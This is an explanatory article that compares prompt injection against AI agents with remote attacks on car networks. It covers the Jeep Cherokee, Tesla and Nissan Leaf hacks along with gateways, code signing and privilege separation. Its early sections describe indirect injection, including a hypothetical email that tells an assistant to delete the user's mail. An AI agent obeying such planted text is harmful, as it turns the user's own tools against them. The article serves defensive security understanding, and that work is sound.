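# Isolating untrusted inputs from privileged actions in AI agents, with lessons from car networks

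## How cars and AI agents both mix untrusted input with privileged actions

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on its output. By itself, the model only takes in and produces text. Once a developer connects it to a mailbox, a browser or a bank card, its output can send messages, change files and spend money. Agents also read a lot of text written by strangers, who can word an email or a web page so that the agent does something its user never asked for. Security engineers call this attack prompt injection. They have worked on it since 2022 and made it harder to carry out, but they have found no general way to prevent it.

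Carmakers faced a similar problem around 2010. They had given dashboard entertainment systems phone links and internet connections, and those systems shared wiring with the computers that run the engine and the brakes. Researchers showed that an attacker who broke into the radio could interfere with the driving. Carmakers put barriers between the entertainment systems and the driving computers, and researchers then got through several of them.

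Untrusted input is content that an outsider could have written or altered, such as an email, a web page or a signal from a nearby phone. A privileged action is one with effects that the outsider has no right to cause, such as sending out private data or turning the steering wheel. Cars and AI agents combine the two in a single system, usually because customers want the features that this makes possible.

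### The network inside a car

A modern car contains hundreds of small computers, according to *CAIBA* (Wagner, Basels and colleagues, 2025). Each of these electronic control units controls some part of the car, such as the anti-lock brakes, the power steering or the heated seats, and most need information from the others. A separate cable between every pair would take a lot of copper, so carmakers connect the units to a shared pair of wires called the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. Each unit broadcasts short messages that every other unit on the bus receives. All modern cars rely on such a network, according to Foster and Koscher (2015), and many have more than one.

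In its basic format, a CAN message consists of an 11-bit identifier, a few control bits, up to 8 bytes of data and a checksum. The identifier labels the kind of message, such as wheel speed, and each unit uses it to select the messages it needs. The checksum helps detect transmission errors caused by electrical noise, but it doesn't prevent forgery, because an attacker can compute a correct checksum for a false message. Nothing in the message proves who sent it, so a brake unit that receives a well-formed command cannot check whether it came from the cruise control or the radio.

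Wagner and colleagues trace this gap to the 1980s, when the designers of CAN assumed that a car would be physically isolated. The design made sense on that assumption, because anyone able to put a message on the wires was already inside the car and could cut a cable instead. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes a similar objection from 2010, when researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego had just shown that messages injected onto a car's bus could change the speedometer display, stop the engine and affect the brakes. Critics replied that an attacker with that much access had easier ways to do harm. A year later the same groups sent the messages from a distance, after getting their own code running in the car through the radio's music-file software, the Bluetooth software and the unit that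 handles the car's remote communications.

Proof of origin has been awkward to add to CAN because a basic message has room for only 8 bytes, and a digital signature, the usual tool, takes at least 32. AUTOSAR SecOC, an industry standard that several manufacturers are now adopting, instead reserves part of each message, for example 28 of the 64 data bits, for a tag that the sender computes with a secret key shared by all the units. The tag stops a stranger who clips a device onto the wires, but not an attacker who controls one of the car's own units, because that unit holds the key and can produce valid tags for messages that only another unit should send. Wagner and colleagues built a prototype that prevents this with an extra device on the bus, which alters each tag in transit so that only messages from the true sender end up with a valid one. Industry stakeholders told GAO, the audit office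 of the US Congress, for a 2016 report that manufacturers cannot add message authentication to existing vehicles and must build it in during a design and production process of about five years.

The head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen, usually takes input from more kinds of outside sources than any other unit in the car. It runs entertainment, navigation and phone connections, and may receive data over Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, a cellular link, a USB socket and broadcast radio. It also needs to exchange messages with the rest of the car for ordinary functions, such as changing the cabin temperature from the touchscreen. In the 2014 Jeep Cherokee that Valasek and Miller took over remotely, the head unit was connected to both of the car's CAN buses, including the one that served the brakes and steering.

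Carmakers can place a gateway between such a unit and the controls. The gateway connects two networks and controls which messages cross between them. Unlike a unit on a shared bus, it can identify which network a message came from. *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), voluntary guidance from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), advises manufacturers to treat every network beyond a car's wireless interfaces as untrusted. It also advises them to filter traffic at gateways with a strict allow-list, which blocks every message not on the list. Such a list might let the car's speed pass outward to the navigation screen and let almost nothing travel back.

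Diagnostic messages make the list harder to write. Mechanics use these commands to read out faults or to move a part and see whether it works. The commands travel on the same wires as everything else, and Foster and Koscher point out that the law requires interfaces into the network. NHTSA mentions a diagnostic operation that may disable individual brakes, and suggests that manufacturers allow it only at low speed, limit how long it lasts and prevent it from disabling all the brakes at once. An attacker who can deliver such a command doesn't need to find a flaw in the brake unit, because the unit is built to accept it. Researchers have also recovered the keys that guard these functions by reverse-engineering the software of mechanics' tools.

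### One tool call, step by step

An agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call to, for example, read mail, fetch a page or send a message. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, described the common way to connect tools to an agent, and his own simplified version took a few dozen lines of code.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email. The developer's software assembles a text containing the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools with the format for requesting each one, and the user's question. The model reads this text and continues it. Since it has no emails to summarise yet, a sensible continuation is a request in the agreed format that names the mail-search tool and some search terms. The model only writes this request; ordinary software detects it, extracts the terms and runs the search.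 The software then adds the emails it found to the text and feeds it all back to the model, which either writes the summary or requests another tool. This repeats until the model produces an answer.

The problem starts when the software adds the emails, because this puts the words of whoever wrote them in the same text as the words of the developer and the user. A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and works by predicting the next one. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) lists what a commercial product combines into this single sequence: the developer's message, the conversation so far, the tool descriptions, the output of every tool call, and any web pages, documents or reviews that the software has retrieved. David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre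 in December 2025, that the model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

Developers do try to supply the distinction by putting markers around outside text and training models to give a developer's rule precedence over anything in a retrieved document. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder. But the markers are part of the same stream, and the precedence is only a tendency learned in training, so neither is a boundary enforced by separate software. Much like the brake unit on the CAN bus, the model receives messages in the proper form but has no dependable record of who wrote them.

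Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form that expects something like a surname. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the typed text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C warns that web developers who know this history tend to expect an equivalent fix for language models, and thinks there is a good chance that none will ever exist.

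Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the attacker types instructions to the model, usually to get around one of the developer's rules. In indirect injection, the attacker never uses the system but leaves instructions where the model will later read them. Willison illustrates this with a hypothetical assistant named Marvin. A stranger sends the user an email with a sentence addressed to Marvin, telling it to delete all the user's mail. The user then asks Marvin to summarise the latest messages. A good summary would mention the strange request. If the injection works, the model instead writes a correctly formatted request to the deletion tool, and the software carries it out like any other. Filtering emails for the tool-request format would not help, because the email contains only an ordinary English sentence and the model itself produces the formatted request.

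Rijo reports that the company Preamble privately disclosed the direct form to OpenAI in May 2022, that Willison proposed the name that September, and that Kai Greshake and five co-authors described the indirect form in February 2023. The indirect form is more dangerous for agents because a request as ordinary as asking for a summary can trigger it. David C puts the upper limit on the damage at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. That limit has been rising. For example, Rijo reports that Google shipped an agent in July 2026 that books travel and fills in forms without supervision.

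### The confused deputy and privilege separation

In computer security, this kind of failure is called the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own authority. The term is much older than language models and comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s.

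Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could write debugging notes to a file they named. The compiler also collected usage statistics for the company, so the operators had given it permission to write in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging notes. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

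Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the company, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer supplies a capability for the debugging file, the company supplies one for the statistics file, and the compiler uses each to write to the matching file. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

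Willison and David C both apply the idea of the confused deputy to AI assistants. Tymshare's engineers could fix their compiler because it wrote debugging notes and statistics at separate points in its code, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model has no such separate points because it works out its next action from all its input at once. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends fixed safeguards outside the model. He quotes with approval a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to tools the stranger should not use.

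That rule is a strict version of least privilege, a principle from the 1970s that every program and user should hold only the privileges the job requires. Least privilege limits damage but does not eliminate it. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) observed in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* that an attacker who takes over a program still gains whatever privileges the program needed. They addressed this with privilege separation, which splits a program into a part that handles outside input and a part that holds the privileges.

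Provos and colleagues applied this design to OpenSSH, widely used remote login software. An unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. When it needs a privileged action, it sends a request to a second process, the monitor, which checks whether the request is allowed at that stage of the login and ends the session if it is not. An attacker who takes over the first process can therefore only request privileged actions from the monitor. The design limited the damage from security holes known from earlier versions of OpenSSH, and even from some that nobody knew about when they built it. They warned, however, that the channel between the two processes gives attackers a new target. For example, the monitor should never hand over a secret signing key and should only sign data on request.

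A car with a gateway uses much the same design, which NHTSA calls privilege separation. This design is harder to apply to agents. The OpenSSH monitor receives a small set of fixed requests that a short program can check, but an agent often has to act on the content of an email, which is the part that can't be trusted. Willison proposed having one model read untrusted content and another use the tools, but conceded that this would make the assistant worse for users.

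### Why the connection remains

The safest course would be to cut all connections between untrusted input and privileged actions, and both fields recommend this up to a point. NHTSA recommends sending critical safety signals over routes that no external interface can reach, but only "when possible". Willison is stricter. He says a model that reads untrusted content should not be able to take any action that someone could abuse. If it also handles private data, it should not even produce external links or images, because a web address can carry the data out. He admits that this seems to rule out most of what people want an assistant for. Full separation would also limit cars, since drivers want a screen that controls the heating and mechanics need access to the car's systems.

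So the connection between the component that reads untrusted input and the one that takes privileged actions usually stays, and its safety depends on the barrier that developers and carmakers put across it. That barrier has to keep working as the things on either side change, and NHTSA estimates that the average vehicle stays on the road for more than a decade. Hardy insisted that the code for writing debugging notes was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when someone later gave the compiler an extra permission. Similarly, Valasek and Miller found that they could control steering through the CAN bus because carmakers had added automatic parking and lane keeping, which required the steering unit to accept commands from the bus.

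## Jeep and Tesla: gateways that could be reprogrammed from the entertainment side

A gateway can stop a compromised head unit from reaching the driving computers only if the head unit cannot replace the gateway's software. The 2014 Jeep Cherokee and the Tesla Model S that researchers attacked in 2016 both had a component between the entertainment system and the driving computers, but in both cases the attackers loaded their own software onto it from the entertainment side. University researchers had warned carmakers about this kind of arrangement in 2011.

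### The university studies and the industry's reply

The 2010 experiments by the Washington and San Diego researchers did not show how an attacker could get onto a car's network without touching the car. The same groups took up that question in 2011 in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, where Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues called the criticism of their earlier work justifiable and looked for ways into an ordinary, moderately priced sedan from outside. Neither study named its car. Valasek and Miller believed the 2010 car was a Chevrolet Malibu, while Fortune (2016) identified it as a 2009 Chevrolet Impala.

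Checkoway and colleagues grouped the possible routes by how close the attacker has to get to the car. In some, another person unknowingly carries the attack into the car, such as a mechanic who plugs in an infected diagnostic device or an owner who plays a doctored disc. Others use short-range radio such as Bluetooth, and the rest use long-range signals, including the car's own cellular connection. The researchers found working attacks of each kind. Besides exploiting the flaws in the music-file and Bluetooth software, they got in through mechanics' equipment and by calling the car's built-in modem. Any of these attacks could lead to control of the rest of the car.

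An attacker who took over a car's CD player could reach units that had nothing to do with music, because carmakers had connected media systems to the CAN bus. Some were connected so that they could sound chimes or display messages on the console, and others only because mechanics used the same wires to update the software of every unit.

To test remote control, the team compromised two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and made both play a chime with a single command. They also recorded conversations inside the cabin and staged a theft, unlocking and starting the car remotely so an unskilled accomplice could drive it. The accomplice only drove back and forth because the researchers didn't want to break the steering lock. They knew of no real attacks on cars and described scenarios of mass sabotage as highly speculative.

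Almost all the flaws were where code from one company interacted with code from another. Carmakers bought electronic units much as they bought mechanical parts, by writing a specification and paying a supplier for the finished component. They often never saw the source code. A supplier could test its unit against the specification, but the carmaker had no good way to find weaknesses that appeared only when it put the units together.

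Checkoway and colleagues recommended closing unnecessary entrances, monitoring the important channels for odd behaviour and authenticating software updates. They did not recommend separating the networks, because too many of the car's functions depend on the connections. They also said that any unit connected to more than one network should accept new software only from the network least exposed to outsiders. They conceded that this rule would make attacks across networks harder without stopping all of them, and that none of their ideas were new.

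The researchers told General Motors and federal regulators about the flaws but did not publicly name the car. GM took five years to issue a fix, according to a University of Washington (2015) summary of a Wired article. The article attributed the delay partly to the research being so far ahead of its time, and the university attributed it more to a lack of preparation across the industry than to negligence.

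The objection about physical access came up again after Valasek and Miller's first study. They took the 2011 results as proof that remote entry was possible, so they skipped that step and connected laptops directly to a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius. Toyota replied that it and the rest of the industry were focused on preventing attacks from wireless devices outside the vehicle, and that it believed its systems were "robust and secure". The researchers said in Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* that this response was why they decided to attempt a remote attack.

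### The chip inside the Jeep's radio

They chose the car by comparing the designs of many models on how many openings each had to the outside, how hard it would be to reach the safety-critical units from those openings, and what those units could be made to do. The 2014 Jeep Cherokee was one of the three that looked most promising, and it fitted their budget.

The Jeep had two CAN buses. One connected the engine, transmission, brakes and steering, and the other mostly connected comfort features such as the heated seats, air conditioning and powered tailgate. The radio was connected to both, so Valasek and Miller initially guessed that anyone who controlled it could send messages to every unit in the car.

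This was only partly right. The entertainment software ran on one processor in the head unit, and a separate chip handled the connection to the buses. After taking over the entertainment processor, the researchers could change the radio station, the volume and the picture on the screen, but they couldn't send messages of their choice to the brakes. The separate chip was in effect a gateway, and Miller later called it one.

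But the chip accepted new software from the entertainment processor without checking who had written it. After studying the chip's software, Valasek and Miller made a modified version and installed it from the processor they already controlled. The chip then passed on any message they gave it. In OpenSSH, by contrast, the exposed process can send requests to the monitor but cannot rewrite it.

The missing check was probably decisive for this attack. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) doubted that he and his collaborator would have continued if the chip had verified its software. They would have stopped after showing that they could take over the head unit, without affecting the steering or brakes. A better-funded team might have persisted, so his remark suggests that the check would have made the attack harder, but not necessarily impossible.

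The finished attack worked over the cellular network against vehicles anywhere in the United States, as long as they were switched on. It required no action from the driver, and Miller ran it from his living room. The 2015 paper estimated that hundreds of thousands of vehicles were vulnerable, and Miller's later article used the recall figure of 1.4 million.

### What the recall repaired

Fiat Chrysler's American company, FCA US, told the regulator in a chronology that an outside firm testing its security had found the weakness in January 2014 (FCA US, 2015). The radio had a communications port, left open by mistake, that accepted commands from unauthenticated sources. Its firewall allowed outside connections by default instead of blocking them. FCA US began closing the port and tightening the firewall on new 2015 models in July 2014, but owners of 2013 and 2014 models had to wait until July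 2015 for the same changes.

Valasek and Miller reported their findings to FCA US in stages. In October 2014 they disclosed the radio's vulnerable service. In March 2015 they said that they could reprogram the inner chip to send arbitrary messages to the car, and that they planned to present the work in August. In May they added that the service was reachable over the cellular network as well as Wi-Fi. In July they sent advance copies of their paper to FCA US, the radio's manufacturer Harman, the maker of its operating system and NHTSA.

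FCA US released a software update on 16 July 2015, and Wired published its account of the attack on 21 July. The same day, NHTSA asked the company to handle the repair as a safety recall. The company agreed but maintained that the weakness did not meet the legal definition of a defect. Sprint, the cellular carrier, also blocked access to the open port on its network. FCA US said the block took effect nationwide on 23 July, after a successful test in one market the day before, but Valasek and Miller listed it under 24 July.

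The recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles, according to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017). Owners could download the update, have a dealer install it or wait for a USB drive in the post. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that about three-quarters of the vehicles had been repaired by April 2016 and nearly 99% by July 2017. The carrier's block was much faster because it needed nothing from the owners. After the block, cars without the update could be attacked only from up to about 30 metres away, and FCA US estimated that only the 3% of owners who paid for a mobile hotspot were exposed to such attacks.

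After installing the update, Valasek and Miller scanned their Jeep and found that it no longer accepted incoming network connections, though they did not study the patch in detail. FCA US's description of the remedy covers the port, the firewall and the carrier's block, but not the chip between the entertainment processor and the buses, which the researchers had told the company about four months before the update. FCA US may have changed the chip, but its public filings do not show that it did. If the chip still accepted unverified software, anyone who found another way into the radio could have repeated the rest of the attack.

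The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes reports of software flaws, told owners to install the update but called such patching "necessary but insufficient" (*Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled*, 2015). It urged manufacturers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment and remote communications, or to carefully limit access between them. In a letter in September 2015, NHTSA (2015) asked FCA US how the head unit made sure that new software came from an authorised source, and what the cars could do to detect an attack and record evidence of it.

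Some owners sued, arguing that the recall had left ways to reach the cars' critical systems, according to a court opinion that FCA US (2018) included in a Supreme Court filing. A federal court in Illinois dismissed the case in March 2020 because it considered the risk of hacking too hypothetical to give the owners standing to sue, according to Faegre Drinker's *Vehicle Hacking Class Action Runs Out of Gas in Illinois Court* (2020). The court did not decide whether the inner boundary was sound. The owners appealed.

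There is no confirmed case of a criminal using the weakness. *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004* summarises NHTSA's review of 30 complaints and field reports in which owners suspected hacking. Owners or FCA US submitted 26 of them after the Wired article appeared. Most concerned features such as the radio, navigation or air conditioning, and none involved the steering and braking effects that the researchers demonstrated. However, Miller noted that his attack left almost no forensic evidence, so a successful one might have gone unrecognised.

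FCA US also returned to the argument about physical access, stating in its recall report that exploiting the flaws had required expert knowledge, a long time to write the code and physical access to one of the vehicles. This was accurate, since Valasek and Miller bought a Jeep and spent months taking it apart, but they needed physical access only to their own car. Checkoway and colleagues had likewise assumed that any serious attacker could buy a car of the same model as the target, study it and then attack other people's cars remotely.

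### What limited the harm

Even with control of the inner chip, Valasek and Miller could not make the Jeep do whatever they wanted, because some of the control computers had checks of their own. Unlike a gateway, these checks applied no matter where a message came from.

One check dealt with contradictory messages. During an attack, the unit that normally sends a command keeps broadcasting, so the receiving unit gets both genuine and false messages. In the Toyota Prius, the brake unit acted on whichever it received more often. The Jeep's brake unit turned off automatic collision braking when the messages conflicted. The Jeep's parking assistance also shut down when messages conflicted, though the wheel might move slightly first. Either way, the Jeep's driver lost the feature but kept control of the car.

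The other check was on speed, and the two checks together were much stronger than either would have been alone. Most of the Jeep's units ignored diagnostic commands when the car was travelling faster than about 5 to 10 miles per hour, so the researchers could stop the engine or disable the brakes only at low speed. They got around the check for conflicting messages by first silencing the genuine sender, but that also took a diagnostic command, so the speed check still applied.

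They still allowed dangerous attacks. The CERT Coordination Center, citing Wired, reported that the researchers could disable the transmission remotely, and that the driver then had to stop and restart the car to restore it. Losing drive in traffic is dangerous even if the brakes work. The speed limit also depended on the units receiving an accurate speed reading, and Valasek and Miller pointed out that an attacker who could forge that reading might remove the limit.

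A year later they got past the limit. Fowler (2016), in *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method*, reported that the pair had taken control of the same Jeep at high speed by sending false messages on its internal network. SecurityWeek noted that this time they had physical access to the car's systems, so the demonstration did not test whether the radio was still open to attack. It showed how much the car depended on keeping attackers off the network, because the units behind the gateway could still act on false messages from someone who got onto it.

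FCA US again replied that the attack required extensive technical knowledge and a connection to the diagnostic port, according to Digital Trends (2016). But drivers had begun plugging wireless devices into that port, including ones from insurers that track driving in exchange for a discount. Anyone who took over one of these devices could have connected to the port without entering the car.

### Tesla's gateway and code signing

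Researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, attacked a Tesla Model S in 2016. Tesla had also placed a gateway between the head unit and the driving computers to prevent a compromised head unit from sending CAN messages directly. According to Miller, the attackers got past it the same way he and Valasek had gotten past the Jeep's, by reprogramming it. Both gateways were in the right place, but neither verified new code, so the untrusted side could replace their software.

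Gateways need updates, and the head unit is usually the part of the car with an internet connection, a USB socket and enough storage to hold a new version. Sending updates through the head unit avoids the need for a separate connection, but the gateway then takes its software from the most exposed computer in the car, which goes against the advice Checkoway and colleagues gave in 2011.

Tesla responded by adding code signing to the gateway. Code signing lets a device check that software comes from an approved author and that nobody has changed it since. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a signature for each release, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create signatures. An attacker who alters the software invalidates its signature and cannot make a new one without the secret key.

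Code signing lets the head unit deliver the gateway's updates without being trusted to write them. That removed the weakness of 2016, when the gateway accepted any code. But updates still went through the head unit, so an attacker who controlled it could still send software to the gateway and look for mistakes in how the gateway checked it.

Keen's researchers found a way past the signature check in 2017. Tesla fixed the flaws they reported, which closed that bypass but again left the route in place. At the Black Hat security conference in 2018, the group described reaching the gateway again from the entertainment side. An attacker can get past a signature check without breaking the mathematics behind it, because a programming error elsewhere in the update process can let unapproved software through.

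In 2023, a public advisory described a flaw in the signature check on the Model 3's gateway (CVE-2023-32156) and traced it to the way the gateway handled errors during an update. An attacker who already controlled the infotainment system could use the flaw to run code on the gateway. Attackers in 2016 also had to start from the infotainment system, but there was no signature check then.

Code signing still made Tesla's gateway harder to take over. Before Tesla introduced it, taking over the head unit was almost enough to take over the gateway. Afterwards, an attacker needed a second flaw, and Tesla could repair each one that researchers reported. But code signing could not make the gateway independent of the head unit. It also controls only which software runs on the gateway, not which messages that software lets through. In a Nissan Leaf, for example, researchers sent diagnostic commands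 through a gateway that was running its original software.

### Miller's lessons

Miller put code signing first when he looked back on the Jeep work more than three years later, by then working on vehicle security at the self-driving car company Cruise. He wanted to know how many manufacturers had followed Tesla in signing their gateway's software, and how many of the other units in their cars required signed code. An attacker might want to reprogram those other units too, and Miller and Valasek had reprogrammed control units dozens of times during the Jeep research.

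His next lesson was that cars should detect attacks as well as try to prevent them, because no vehicle can be perfectly secure. He and Valasek had successfully attacked the Jeep hundreds of times and disabled more functions than he could remember, but the car never reported a problem to Chrysler or took any significant defensive action. The brake unit's reaction to conflicting messages was a kind of detection, but it only turned off one feature and didn't alert the company.

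Miller suggested that a car that detects an attack could warn the driver and switch off the advanced features that are easiest to abuse. He did not discuss false alarms. Collision braking prevents accidents, so a detector that often turned it off by mistake could do more harm than the attacks it was meant to stop. Reporting a suspected attack to the manufacturer is less risky because it does not change how the car drives.

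He said carmakers should borrow established methods from ordinary corporate security, such as dividing the car's networks, reducing the number of ways in, verifying code and looking for anomalies. He thought the industry needed to apply these methods carefully more than it needed new ideas. Checkoway and colleagues had written much the same eight years earlier, and they explained the delay by saying that cars had not yet faced serious attackers.

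Miller was disappointed by how little research had followed. He and Valasek had published more than 300 pages and all their tools, yet he knew of only one other group, Keen, that had done similar work. Outsiders could not find out how many manufacturers put a gateway between the steering and either the head unit or the diagnostic port. He suspected the manufacturers did not tell each other either. He wanted them to publish this so that they could learn from one another's failures and buyers could compare cars.

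## Nissan Leaf: a gateway that let diagnostic commands through

The 2020 Nissan Leaf had two of the protections Miller wanted in more cars. A gateway separated its head unit from the driving computers, and the chip that connected the head unit to the CAN bus accepted only signed software. Even so, researchers at PCAutomotive, a security company in Budapest, used the internet to turn the steering wheel while the car was moving. Evdokimov and Motspan presented the attack in *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* at Black Hat Asia in 2025.

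Nissan built this car five years after the Jeep recall, but the car is an imperfect test of what carmakers learned from it. This generation of the Leaf dates from the 2018 model year, and the industry's design cycle is five years, so Nissan probably settled parts of the design before the Jeep attack became public. Checkoway and colleagues had already published their warnings in 2011.

### Four barriers

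Bosch made the Leaf's head unit, which could connect to phones over Bluetooth and USB and join Wi-Fi networks. A separate unit provided a cellular connection. As in the Jeep, the head unit had two processors. The main one ran the screen, navigation and phone features, and a smaller chip handled CAN messages.

This split was the first of four barriers. The second was an allow-list of message identifiers. Software on the main processor could ask the chip to send only messages whose identifiers were on the list, but the list did not restrict what those messages contained. The third was a signature check, which the chip ran on its own software at the end of each update and at every startup. The fourth was a central gateway, which filtered traffic between the head unit's network and the others. Nissan's service manual describes it as a six-channel gateway, according to Car Hacking Wiki's *CAN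 Gateway*.

The researchers studied these parts on a workbench. They bought several units on eBay, but an anti-theft measure required the units to authenticate one another, so they collected more parts from a Budapest scrapyard and worked out how to satisfy the check.

The researchers got into the main processor through errors in its Bluetooth software. The head unit accepted a new phone only while a particular menu was open, so an attacker had to wait for the owner to open it or find a way to prompt them to do so. To keep control after a restart, the researchers used a flaw in the processor's start-up checks that had been publicly listed since 2017. They could then send commands from anywhere over the car's own cellular connection, because the head unit's firewall limited outgoing connections but left one routine kind of internet traffic unfiltered.

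### How the researchers took over the chip

Evdokimov and Motspan considered three ways to get from the main processor to the CAN bus. They could send requests the normal way, but the allow-list permitted only a few kinds of message. They could replace the chip's software, as Valasek and Miller had done in the Jeep, but signature checks protected it. So they looked for a mistake in how the chip handled requests.

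The chip accepted many types of request and handled each with separate code. The code for one type copied data from the request into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit. An earlier step limited the length of the request, but the limit was larger than the space. This flaw is called a stack buffer overflow, and the excess data can overwrite the values that determine which code runs next. The chip also lacked common protections that make such flaws harder to exploit.

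NVD's *CVE-2025-32058* (2026), the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that an attacker who controls the main processor can run code on the chip and then send any CAN message on the connected bus. The allow-list no longer restricts the attacker, who now controls the software that enforces it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32058* (2026), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry, lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10.

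The signature check correctly confirmed that the chip was loading Bosch's software, but genuine software with a mistake in it also passes such a check. The attackers took over the original software while it was running, so they didn't need to load a modified version.

Provos and colleagues had warned about this kind of attack in 2003. Their OpenSSH monitor accepted few requests, so there was less code that could contain a mistake. The Leaf's chip accepted so many that Evdokimov and Motspan described its attack surface, the total code an attacker can reach, as huge. Bosch could have reduced it by removing requests the head unit didn't need, although the code handling the remaining requests could still have contained an error.

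### The gateway's rules

Once the researchers controlled the chip, they could send any message on the head unit's own network. But a message still had to cross the gateway to reach the steering.

The gateway had strict rules for ordinary messages. It let through four to nine identifiers from the head unit's network to each of four other networks. The shortest list was for the chassis network, which, according to Car Hacking Wiki's *CAN Buses*, connects the power steering, the anti-lock brakes and the brake control module. The gateway blocked everything from the head unit to a fifth network, used for diagnostics.

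But the rules also let all 256 identifiers reserved for diagnostic messages through to each of those four networks. That is an eighth of the identifiers the basic CAN format allows. The gateway therefore blocked most ordinary messages from the head unit but passed the ones mechanics use to move parts of the car.

A gateway has to accept diagnostic commands from at least one source, but mechanics' equipment normally plugs into the diagnostic port. So Nissan could have made the gateway accept these commands from the port and refuse them from the head unit, unless one of the head unit's features depended on them.

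At least one feature, the anti-theft check, may have needed the gateway to let some diagnostic identifiers through. During the check, the head unit exchanged messages with another control unit, using identifiers in the diagnostic range. If that unit was on the far side of the gateway, the rules needed an exception for those messages. That would explain a few open identifiers, but hardly all 256. Nissan has not publicly explained the rule.

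### What the researchers could control

The researchers bought Nissan's workshop equipment and observed its traffic to find out which diagnostic commands the Leaf accepted. They then demonstrated the attack with two colleagues in the car and a third at a laptop. Glon (2025) described in *Hackers Manage To Take Control of Nissan Leaf’s Steering Remotely* how the one with the laptop tracked the car, recorded the passengers' conversation and played it back through the speakers. He then sounded the horn, folded the mirrors, ran the wipers and yanked the steering wheel. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) also lists the doors, windows and lights, and confirms that the steering attack worked while the car was moving.

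As in the Jeep, the attackers steered the Leaf through its driver-assistance features, by sending a command to the driver-assistance computer. The published accounts do not give the car's speed during the attack, so it is unclear whether the Leaf, like most of the Jeep's units, accepted diagnostic commands only at low speed.

The researchers did not control the throttle or the brakes, according to newmobility.news' *Hackers gain remote control of 2020 Nissan Leaf, including steering* (2025). TechSpot's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely* lists braking among the systems they controlled, but the researchers' slides include no braking command.

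The gateway probably wasn't the reason for this, because its rules let diagnostic messages through to the chassis network, where the brake units are. The brake units may have rejected diagnostic commands, as some of the Jeep's control units did, or the researchers may not have found or tried one that worked.

### Missing, broken and too wide

The steering attack probably needed both faults. If the chip had been secure, the attackers could have sent only the messages on its allow-list. If the gateway had refused diagnostic commands from the head unit, attackers who controlled the chip could have reached the driving networks only with messages that used the few ordinary identifiers the gateway let through.

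The two faults were of different kinds, and neither was the same as the Jeep's. The Jeep's chip and Tesla's first gateway had no signature check. An engineer can find a missing check by reading the design and asking what stops the head unit from replacing the software.

The Leaf's chip would have passed that review because its design included an allow-list and a signature check. A programming error broke its protection, and someone could find that error only by examining or testing the code. Such an error is comparatively easy to repair once found. Bosch could add the missing length check without removing anything the driver uses.

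The gateway's list of permitted messages was too broad. As far as anyone has reported, its software enforced the list correctly, so testing the enforcement would not have revealed the problem. Finding it required checking which feature needed each entry and what else a sender could do with that entry. Narrowing the list is also riskier than correcting a program, because an entry that looks unnecessary may support an undocumented function.

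Canis Automotive Labs acknowledges in its *Security Gateway Overview* (2022), which describes its own gateway, that an attack might use the traffic a gateway legitimately allows. Better code cannot prevent such an attack. Allow-lists in AI assistants can be too broad in the same way, for example when an approved web address leads to a service that forwards data elsewhere.

### Nissan, Bosch and the question of a fix

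PCAutomotive sent its findings to Nissan on 2 August 2023. The two sides then discussed the severity of the findings by email for about four months. In January 2024 the researchers sent a video of the complete attack, and about three weeks later Nissan confirmed the vulnerabilities, began planning its response and accepted their plan to publish. Nissan also told the researchers to apply for CVE numbers themselves, which identify flaws in a public catalogue so that manufacturers and security teams can track them.

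In response to the application, MITRE, which helps run the catalogue, referred the researchers to Bosch's product security team, and they wrote to it on 10 September 2024. Bosch replied the next day that it had received no information about the vulnerabilities from Nissan. By then more than 13 months had passed since the first report, and more than seven since Nissan had confirmed it. This account comes from the timeline in Evdokimov and Motspan's slides, and Nissan has not publicly given its own version.

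The delay mattered because Bosch made the head unit and was best placed to fix its software. The researchers thought other devices might share the Bluetooth flaws, and Bosch could also check whether it had sold the same code to other carmakers. PCAutomotive sent Bosch its full findings on 23 September.

Bosch accepted the plan to publish in March 2025 but declined to register the flaws and referred the researchers to the Automotive Security Research Group. That group reserved the CVE number for the chip's flaw on 3 April 2025, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32058* (2026), but published the entry only on 15 February 2026. Anyone who relied on the catalogue therefore learned of the flaw two and a half years after Nissan did.

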